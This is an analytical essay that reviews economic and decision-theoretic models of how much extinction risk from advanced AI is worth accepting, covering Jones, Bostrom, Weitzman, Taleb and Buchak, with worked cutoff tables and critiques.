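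The 0.28% and the 196 years are almost the same result. At a 3% discount rate, everything that happens after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the value of the whole future, so the planner considers certain extinction in year 196 about as bad as a 1-in-360 chance of extinction now.

These cutoffs are far lower than Jones's, and curvature is not the main reason. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Death is then roughly as bad as living on a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $20 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones derives from people's actual choices. Putting Jones's value of 6 into the same model, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, changes the cutoffs dramatically:

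| γ | Cutoff found by Growiec and Prettner | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The shortest acceptable wait before certain extinction also falls, from 196 years to about 63. The claim that a planner with realistic preferences would reject almost any extinction risk therefore depends on a value of life far above what people's behaviour suggests. At the usual value, the planner is still cautious but would accept risks of around 10% in return for such rapid growth.

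The findings on willingness to pay hold up better. Even with log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80%. The planner's world is growing by 30% a year, so an 87.5% cut sets it back by only about seven years. A society that hasn't yet had that growth would find such a cut much harder to bear.

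### Paying to reduce the risk

People can also try to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much safety is worth to people now alive. The Covid-19 pandemic is a rough comparison. The virus threatened to kill about 0.3% of people, and the United States reduced its economic activity by nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Jones warns against relying too heavily on the comparison, since 4% wasn't necessarily the right amount.

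The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. If Americans value their lives at $10 million each, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. The $10 million figure is based on much smaller risks, of 1 in 100,000, but simple multiplication is still fairly accurate for a 1% risk. In the γ = 2 example, someone would give up 5.7% of their consumption for the rest of their life to avoid a 1% risk, close to the 6% that multiplication gives.

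Removing the whole risk would be worth $100,000, but safety spending might remove only part of it. Jones's model starts with a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that can be removed. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

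The headline recommendation doesn't fit the value of life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with the loss of one year's consumption, which makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. The simulations use the same equation, so they probably recommend too much spending as well.

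Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's central assumptions about how effective the spending is, it would lower a 1% risk by only about 0.03 points, but it would pay for itself if the original risk were above roughly 2.5%. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. There is therefore a good case for spending 1% of GDP if those researchers are roughly right or the spending is more effective than Jones assumes.

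Both calculations leave out everyone not yet born. When Jones added a modest concern for future people to the model, the value of survival roughly tripled and the recommended share of GDP rose from 15.8% to 29.5%. Both figures are probably too high, but tripling the value of survival would make spending 1% of GDP just about worthwhile even for a 1% risk. People may not act on such a concern, though. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) found that a risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

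### How far the assumptions matter

The hazard in Jones's first model could be much too low. Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months. If that catastrophe were as bad as extinction, the AI would be acceptable under Jones's rule only if consumption grew about 256-fold every year, which nobody expects. The rule is more useful than any of the invented numbers because people can apply it to their own estimates of growth and danger.

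It also overstates the case for AI, because Jones's first model assumes that the economy doesn't grow unless the AI is running. Suppose that consumption would grow by 2% a year without it and that the planner discounts the future at 2%. AI then adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and extinction destroys a future that would have become richer anyway. At a 1% hazard, the log planner runs the AI for 10 years instead of 40 and accepts a 9.5% risk instead of 33%. The planner with γ = 2 never starts. On the scale used earlier, one year of AI would add about 2 points to the score, but a 1% chance of losing a future worth 325 points subtracts 3.25.

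Waiting could change that answer if people used the time to make AI safer. If each year's delay reduced the hazard by about a tenth, the planner with γ = 2 would do best to wait roughly 30 years and then switch the AI on. A delay of less than six years would achieve nothing, because the AI would still be too dangerous to use by then. Testing only short delays can therefore miss the best plan. An extension of Jones's model that allowed for pauses had a similar problem. Its code found the best pause among nearby options instead of the best overall, and a correction in August 2025 showed that longer pauses were worthwhile in cases where the original results had recommended none.

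A more serious objection to the low cutoffs is that growth in consumption may be a poor measure of what AI could bring. The richest person in 1800 couldn't buy antibiotics or a flight to another continent at any price. If AI invents equally important things, it could raise the ceiling on utility. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, raising the ceiling from 7 to 10 would increase the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7% to 35%. Jones found that longer lives would have a similarly large effect. The argument from diminishing returns shows that more of what people already buy is not worth much extinction risk, but we can infer little from it about the value of things that don't exist yet.

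The extinction risk cutoff also depends on how value rises with population. In Jones's models, population growth lowers the discount rate, and every additional person counts in full. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, supposed that AI would raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The cutoff was 52% if value rose in proportion to population, 36% if it rose with the logarithm of population, and 8% if it levelled off faster. Harsimony took the logarithm from the Kelly rule, hoping to avoid ruin, but set the present population to 1, whose log is 0. A world with today's population therefore has no more value than an empty one in the log version, which greatly understates the loss from extinction.

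All these models also treat a dangerous AI as one that kills everybody. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes the harm without asking what incentives a misaligned AI would have to hurt or help people. The cutoffs apply only to extinction, and a forecast of a 20% chance that an AI has the wrong goals might mean a much smaller chance of extinction.

Finally, Jones's planner sees no difference between an AI that is certain to kill a tenth of the population and one with a 10% chance of killing everyone, because each person faces the same 10% chance of death. Many people think the second is much worse because it could leave nobody to rebuild and have children, while the first would leave nine tenths of humanity alive. Jones accepts that this view could justify lower cutoffs.

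## Longer lives for people now alive: why some accept high risk

Jones's planner cares about each person's overall chance of dying, whatever the cause. An AI that cures diseases therefore offsets some of the extinction risk it brings. Jones describes deaths from disease and deaths from extinction as being "in the same units". If AI adds a 0.5% annual risk of extinction but also cuts annual mortality from other causes by 0.5 percentage points, each person's chance of surviving the next 30 years stays the same.

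### What lower mortality does to the cutoffs

The cutoffs in the previous section apply if mortality stays at 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones also considered an AI that halves mortality to 0.5% and so doubles life expectancy to 200 years. As before, all the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption.

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
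|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 27% |

At γ = 2, longer life accounts for nearly all of the cutoff. Halving mortality without any extra growth would give a cutoff of about 26%. Wealth can raise the utility of a year only from 6 to 7, but each extra year of life adds at least another 6. Spending has diminishing returns within a year, because people run out of useful things to buy, while the model adds the utility of each year together.

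Only discounting limits the value of those extra years. The planner discounts the future at 2% a year, half of which is due to mortality. At that rate, one unit of utility a year is worth 1/0.02 = 50 units in total. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises the total to 66.7. A 25% risk of losing everything would bring the total back to 50, so halving mortality accounts for most of the 29%.

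With very low discounting, the cutoffs rise above 90%. Jones lowered the part of the discount rate that isn't mortality from 1% to −0.45%, which can be negative because births offset impatience. Adding mortality gives a combined rate of 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future is worth about eleven times as much with AI, and the cutoff for infinite consumption is 91% at γ = 2. Without the fall in mortality, the same change lowered the cutoff to 3.1%. A planner who cares more about the future should therefore accept much more risk for an AI that lengthens lives, but less for one that only makes people richer.

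The 91% figure is sensitive to how close the combined rate comes to zero. With −0.3% in place of −0.45%, it would be 72%. It also depends on people who don't exist yet, because the model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality means a larger population. Jones gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, a fixed lifespan and no discounting. Doubling the lifespan then doubles total utility and justifies a 50% risk.

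The calculation still gives 29% if nobody else is ever born and people now alive discount their own futures by 1% a year. A selfish person with ordinary impatience could therefore accept a risk of more than one in four if AI would double their life expectancy.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes this selfish case much further. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task. In his earlier argument about space settlement, Bostrom gave full weight to future generations and favoured patience. In the new paper, he adopts the person-affecting view and asks what would be best for people now alive.

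Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette, who can put down the gun and be safe.

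The basic model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x for the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

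(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

which means that x must be below 97.1%. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be annual mortality before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Life expectancy at constant mortality m is 1/m, so launching gives more quality-adjusted years if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
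|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he picked the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even at quite high levels of risk. The top row illustrates this with a more believable gain of 20 years, about what people might get if AI cured many diseases but not ageing. That gain would justify a one-in-three risk of immediate death for someone who only wanted to maximise their expected years.

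Discounting future years of life lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44% in Bostrom's middle case, which uses a rate of 3% a year. At that rate, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 of today's years, compared with 18 for a life expectancy of 40. Even immortality would raise the cutoff only to 45%. If life expectancy after the launch is 1,400 years and life is also twice as good, the cutoff is 72%.

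### How much a very long life is worth

These figures assume that, apart from any discounting, the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the coming year. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, even with an extra year or $10,000 added. Someone who valued each year equally would accept that offer.

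To allow for this, Bostrom applied the CRRA formula to years of life with γ = 0.26, a typical value from health economics, which makes the utility of T years proportional to T^0.74. This γ measures curvature in lifespan, so it isn't comparable with the γ of 1 or 2 for consumption. With 3% discounting and life twice as good after the launch, the cutoff drops from 72% to about 61%. The effect is also modest in the version of the model where delay makes AI safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait lengthens from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch falls from about 25% to 21%.

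The result depends much more on the shape of the utility curve at very long lifespans. This is easier to see in a simplified calculation that treats the 40 and 1,400 years as certain lengths of life, ignores discounting, and sets the utility of death at zero. The cutoff is then 1 − u(40)/u(1400).

| Utility of T more years | Cutoff for 80 years | Cutoff for 1,400 years | Cutoff for endless life |
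|---|---|---|---|
| T | 50% | 97% | any risk below 100% |
| T^0.74 | 40% | 93% | any risk below 100% |
| T^0.5 | 29% | 83% | any risk below 100% |
| T/(T + 40) | 25% | 49% | 50% |
| T/(T + 10) | 10% | 19% | 20% |

The last two curves have a ceiling. With T/(T + 40), 40 years of life provide half of the most value a life can have, so no lifespan could justify a risk above 50%. The T^0.5 and T/(T + 40) curves give nearly the same acceptable risk for doubling a life, but differ by 34 percentage points for a life of 1,400 years. This makes it hard to tell such curves apart by asking people about ordinary lifespans. Asking directly about much longer lives might not help much either, because most people have never thought seriously about living for a thousand years.

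The γ = 0.26 curve seems to overstate people's tolerance for risk even for ordinary lifespans. Someone who followed it would accept a 40% chance of dying today in return for 80 more years instead of 40, and I doubt many healthy people would. If the highest risk a person would accept in that choice were 10%, the highest they would accept for 1,400 years would be only 19% under the curve in the last row, or 42% under a power curve fitted to the same choice.

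Bostrom did test a bounded curve, but even a successful launch takes people less than a quarter of the way to its ceiling. Over that range the curve is almost a straight line, so it gives a cutoff of about 69%, compared with 61% for the T^0.74 curve. The statement that substantial risk aversion "does not radically alter the overall picture" holds for the curves in the paper, but not for people who think a few hundred good years would be nearly as good as a thousand.

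Some people would put the limit lower still. They hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, and that a healthy 90-year-old with living friends and plenty to look forward to would want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their next year, but much weaker evidence about the value of a 900th year of life, or about how much risk a 30-year-old should take now to reach it.

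### Whether 97% is an acceptable risk

According to a footnote in the paper, x can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at the launch. One reader pointed out that the basic model therefore assigns the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, and the gamble seems even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors.

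Bostrom replied in the online discussion that 97% is only the level of risk up to which launching would raise life expectancy in the model, not a claim about how much risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the gains are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years. Bostrom added that there may be reasons to distinguish a lottery that kills people from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

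The reply is correct about the basic model, but the abstract's claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting" rests on the paper's later models. Those models add discounting and diminishing value, but they still give no weight to whether anyone is left afterwards.

Other readers made the same complaint more broadly. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand and a world that doesn't end. Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had followed the same rule, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

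Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks it may deserve some weight in a broader view, so it is worth working out. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. This seems to me to be the real gap in the model, because someone can care mostly about people now alive and still think extinction is much worse than eight billion separate deaths.

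Bostrom left people's desire for the world to continue as a topic for later work, but a small extension of the simplified calculation shows roughly how much it matters. Suppose a person values both their own life and humanity's survival for its own sake, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence.

| Value placed on humanity's survival | Cutoff if utility is T | Cutoff if utility is T/(T + 40) |
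|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 49% |
| As much as one's own next 40 years | 94% | 32% |
| Ten times as much | 76% | 8% |

A selfish person who values every year equally hardly changes their mind, because 1,400 years is such a large gain. If the value of a long life has a ceiling, caring about the world's survival as much as about one's own remaining years lowers the cutoff by a third. The two objections are therefore much stronger together than either alone.

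Delay gives a similar result. One reader reran Bostrom's undiscounted timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. The risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

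### Old and young, rich and poor

People now alive don't all have the same interests. If utility is T, the cutoff is 99% for someone with 10 years left and 96% for someone with 60, so they nearly agree. If utility is T/(T + 40), the cutoffs are 79% and 38%. Young people also have time to wait for safer AI, while many old people would die before it arrived. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than those who are healthy and comfortable.

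Many people care about relatives of other ages. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That is plausible for the launch date but less so for the size of the risk, since many grandparents would refuse to risk a child's life to extend their own.

Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. It usually favours an earlier launch, because people with little time left, or with hard lives, have less to lose and more to gain. But the conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If having little time left makes someone badly off, the old get extra weight. The "full cup" view gives extra weight to the young, because they haven't yet had their 70 years, and the best launch date would then be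 considerably later. Bostrom rejects the idea that having already lived longer weakens someone's claim. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old would both die at 30 without the same drug, the 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim to it.

All these comparisons assume that everyone gets the treatment. Bostrom sets aside the question of who gains most from AI, but the distribution of gains can change how much risk is acceptable. If only 1% of people received the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, average life expectancy would be about 54 years and the cutoff for the population as a whole would be 25%. The other 99% would gain no years, so if longer life were the only benefit, they should accept no risk.

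The cutoff would also fall if people could live much longer without superintelligence. Suppose ordinary medical research, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years. Someone whose utility is T would still accept a risk of up to 86% for 1,400 years, but someone whose utility is T/(T + 40) would accept only up to 14%. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough, or even the firm prospect of one, could justify a much longer delay. Several commenters complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it models progress in AI safety in detail. I think the complaint is fair, because the surgery comparison depends on the patient having no other treatment.

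### Consent

A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a few developers or officials might decide for everyone whether to launch superintelligence, and nobody could opt out if the launch failed. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

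Häggström also objects that the paper replaces people's preferences with their well-being. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, Häggström expects they wouldn't name even 1% and would think the question was mad. Overruling them on the grounds that they have misunderstood their own interests would be extreme paternalism. Häggström's guess isn't survey evidence, and people do accept small risks of death for much smaller benefits. But nobody has shown that most people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables.

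When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the options. Similarly, one can study how a launch date would affect different people without settling who should choose it. Bostrom also expects the actual decision-making processes to fall short of full legitimacy, so it is useful to know which way to push them.

Häggström is not satisfied by such distinctions. He calls the paper's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that others may draw from it. Bostrom does state that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also summarizes it in practical terms: move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to slow down before full deployment. Readers can reasonably take that summary as advice, and it leaves out future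 generations.

Consent is harder to apply here than in a hospital, because refusing also affects other people. A ban might take away a dying person's only chance of survival, even if that person would gladly accept the risk, while a launch would endanger billions who never agreed to it. Even if a majority voted for a launch, more than three billion people could still oppose it. Someone who sees no moral difference between killing people and failing to save them might treat the two cases alike. Most people do see a difference, so they have reason to demand much wider agreement for a launch than for a delay.

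## Giving ruin and the worst cases extra weight

Every cutoff so far comes from a probability-weighted average of outcomes. Concave utility makes decisions based on that average more cautious, but a 2% chance of ruin still counts twice as much as a 1% chance. Some people think this treats ruin too lightly. They may argue that the average doesn't exist when we know too little about extreme outcomes, that nobody should calculate one when ruin is possible, or that bad outcomes deserve more weight than their probabilities give them.

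### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked what expected utility theory recommends when a catastrophe is possible but its probability is very uncertain. Worse outcomes are less likely but do more damage, and the answer depends on how these effects balance.

Suppose γ = 2, so that utility is a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption. Each tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss about ten times larger. If each tenfold fall is also 100 times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is five times less likely, it adds twice as much as the one before, and the expected loss is infinite.

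Both of these distributions have fat tails, meaning that the probability of outcomes falls relatively slowly as they become more extreme. Nordhaus (2010) points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about how much consumption growth varies makes the tail fat enough to produce infinite expected values. Growth follows a bell curve, but people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible widths gives a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. Weitzman applied this to the logarithm of consumption, so the probability of a disaster falls much more slowly than the damage grows. One guaranteed extra unit of future consumption then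 has infinite expected value for any γ above zero, and if γ is greater than 1, the expected loss is infinite too. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman argued that the vaguer the estimate of a danger's probability, the more the danger matters. People often do the opposite, ignoring tiny probabilities because the estimates are so speculative. He listed "runaway computer systems" alongside about half a dozen other possible catastrophes, though at the time he thought climate change was much more worrying. Advanced AI seems to fit his assumptions well, because nobody has experience living with systems far more capable than people.

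### Capping the loss

Weitzman made the loss from a disaster finite by setting a lowest possible level of consumption, at which people die, because he didn't think society should give up an infinite amount to avoid a disaster. He tied that level to a number λ (lambda), which works like the value of a statistical life and measures how much consumption society would give up for a small cut in the risk of catastrophe. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, the lowest level is 1/(1 + λ).

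Weitzman suggested a λ of about 100 for an individual life, and perhaps 1,000 or more for civilisation. He calculated that at 1,000, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. The rest of this table follows from the same formula:

| λ | Share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% risk | Highest extinction risk worth taking for infinite wealth |
|---|---|---|
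| 6 | 3% | 14% |
| 100 | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.01% |

The top row is Jones's planner with γ = 2. Jones's 6 is the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, and Weitzman's 100 is the value of a whole life relative to the same amount. For an AI that would make people permanently richer, Jones's comparison is the right one, so anyone who uses 100 or more needs another reason, such as the value of future generations. At high values of λ, multiplying λ by ten divides the acceptable risk by about ten. The cap makes the answer finite, but the answer depends almost entirely on λ, which nobody knows, and Weitzman said much the same about his own solution.

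Nordhaus defended a finite cap with the example of an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. With no cap and γ above 1, society should spend the money even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰, which nobody would do. Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries since 1950, and found that the theorem would apply to a tail of that shape only if γ were at least 4. But the wars and revolutions behind those falls never wiped out a country, let alone humanity, so this record is weak evidence about AI.

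Capping each person's loss may not cap society's total loss. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, agrees that the theorem doesn't hold for choices between policies if utility is bounded. But he also constructed a society in which each person's loss is bounded and the total is still infinite. Suppose that, in some disaster, each step up a scale of risk aversion doubles a person's loss, while the number of people at that step falls by less than half, so the total has no limit. With eight billion people the total would be finite, but a few extremely risk-averse people could account for most of it.

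The theorem implies that an AI developer would be wrong to dismiss a risk as too speculative to count, and that anyone making a calculation should state what value they put on human survival. It doesn't give developers a cutoff. Weitzman also saw that several options could have fat tails at once, as nuclear power and geoengineering might for climate change. If building AI and refusing to build it both have an infinite expected loss, a developer can't rank them by expected loss.

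### Ruling out ruin

The precautionary principle is a way to choose without calculating an average. A well-known version is the 1998 Wingspread statement, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Humanity must adopt AI safeguards before it's too late* (2026) applies to AI. The statement calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has established the cause, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

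Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a narrower but much stricter version of the precautionary principle. If an action could cause harm that spreads everywhere and can never be undone, they argue that nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, however large the benefits. For everything else, including nuclear energy, whose harm they consider comparatively limited, they accept weighing harms against benefits. According to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has accused AI executives of playing Russian roulette.

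Taleb and colleagues' main argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate when repeated. If a 1-in-10,000 risk is reasonable to take once, it is reasonable to take again, but after 10,000 repetitions the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is 99%. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. This holds if the risk keeps recurring at the same size, but not if it shrinks quickly enough. If one step in AI development carried a 1% risk and each later step carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would never reach 2%.

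Taleb and colleagues also argue that because ruin lasts forever, its harm is infinite and outweighs any possible gain, which must be finite. But if the future is endless, a permanent improvement in people's lives would also last forever, and by the same reasoning its value would be infinite. If humanity would die out eventually anyway, extinction takes away only the years in between, a vast but finite loss. Their stronger argument is that destroying everything is much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. That is a good reason to give extinction a very large weight, though not an infinite one.

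The usual objection to such a strict rule is that no option is free of risk. Refusing to build AI leaves humanity exposed to asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, some of which AI might help prevent. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero. The Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years, so natural events that could destroy everything must be extremely rare, but new technologies that affect the whole world have no such record.

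This reply deals with asteroids but not with nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which are as new and as global as AI. If every option carries a real risk of ruin, the closest workable rule is to choose the one with the lowest total risk. Suppose humanity faces a 5% chance of extinction from other causes this century, and an AI that turned out to be safe would cut that to 1%. Building the AI then lowers the total risk as long as the AI's own chance of causing extinction is below about 4%. To apply this rule, people would have to estimate the same probabilities that the principle was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule would also give no weight to any other benefit, so a one-in-a-billion difference in extinction risk would outweigh a cure for cancer.

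People can also disagree about which risks are practically zero. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the changes come from human design and can spread worldwide, unlike the small local variations in nature. Weitzman thought a disaster from these crops was extremely unlikely, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature. Both arguments rely on the long record of natural evolution, and AI developers have no comparable record.

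Under Taleb and colleagues' rule, a developer that publicly says AI could kill everyone should stop until it can show that its AI is almost certainly safe. A cap on monthly hazard would be weaker because it allows some risk. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the European Union has officially applied the precautionary principle through its AI Act, but the Act's version is much milder, since companies may release powerful models without proving that catastrophe is almost impossible.

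### The independence axiom

Most decision theorists want a rule that can compare two risky options, even when both could end in ruin. Expected utility theory does this, but it requires the independence axiom, under which mixing the same third gamble into two others in the same proportion should never change which of them you prefer. The reasoning is that the third gamble is the same on both sides, so it shouldn't affect the choice. The French economist Maurice Allais found choices in which it does. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, describes them using a random number from 1 to 100. With commonly used prizes, the four options are:

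| Option | If the number is 1 | If it is 2 to 11 | If it is 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| A2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| A3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| A4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer A1 to A2, because they don't want to risk losing a certain million. They also prefer A4 to A3, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But the two pairs differ only in the last column, where both options in each pair pay the same.

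No utility function fits both preferences. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of x. Preferring A1 means 1 > 0.1x + 0.89, so x must be below 1.1. Preferring A4 means 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1.

A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out three possible responses. One is to call the preferences irrational. Another is to describe the outcomes more fully, since winning nothing after turning down a certain million may feel worse than just winning nothing. The third, which Buchak prefers, is to give up expected utility theory.

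### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's theory starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements on it. If the outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, then

REU = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The risk function r runs from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the chances of doing better count for less, so bad outcomes have more influence.

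Suppose an AI project has a 90% chance of raising the value of the world from 1 to 1.2 and a 10% chance of reducing it to 0. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which is better than a sure 1. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.81 × 1.2 = 0.97, which is worse. Squaring also allows both of the common preferences in Allais's choices, as long as x, the utility of the largest prize, is between 1.21 and 2.99 (where winning nothing has utility 0 and the middle prize has utility 1).

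The same squaring lowers the cutoffs worked out earlier for permanent rises in consumption:

| Utility function | Doubling: average | Doubling: squared | 55-fold rise: average | 55-fold rise: squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + log c | 10% | 5% | 40% | 23% |
| 7 − 1/c | 8% | 4% | 14% | 7% |

For small risks, squaring cuts the acceptable risk roughly in half, which is a modest change compared with the effect of λ or of the value people put on a very long life.

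Risk weighting can also explain why someone would refuse Cowen's double or nothing while still believing that two Earths are twice as good as one. Squaring the probability makes a 51% chance of two Earths worth 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 Earths, so the player would refuse. But if the risk of ruin fell to 9% a round, the gamble would be worth 1.66 Earths, and a player following Buchak's theory would accept it every round, making eventual ruin almost certain.

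A developer also has to decide whose attitude to risk to use. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous slope. They agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but five would accept the risk of going on and three wouldn't. The leader must decide for everyone, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Buchak goes further and holds that someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk they don't know should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew would give cautious people extra weight but not a veto, because with a veto a government could never build a nuclear power station. Either view would make it hard for a company's leaders to use their own taste for risk to justify gambling with everyone's lives.

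### Sticking to a plan

As the lecture notes *Risk* explain, the standard defence of the independence axiom is that people who violate it make bad choices when they decide in stages. Someone who squares probabilities and gives $5 million a utility of 1.5 chooses A1, worth 1 to them, over A2, worth 0.985.

Suppose they can wait to choose until they hear whether the number is above 11. If it is, they get $1 million either way. If it isn't, they choose between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. They now value the gamble at 1.24, so they will take it. Waiting therefore leaves them with A2, the option they wanted to avoid, and they would pay not to hear the information. A developer with such preferences might turn down a free safety test for fear of what its managers would do with the result.

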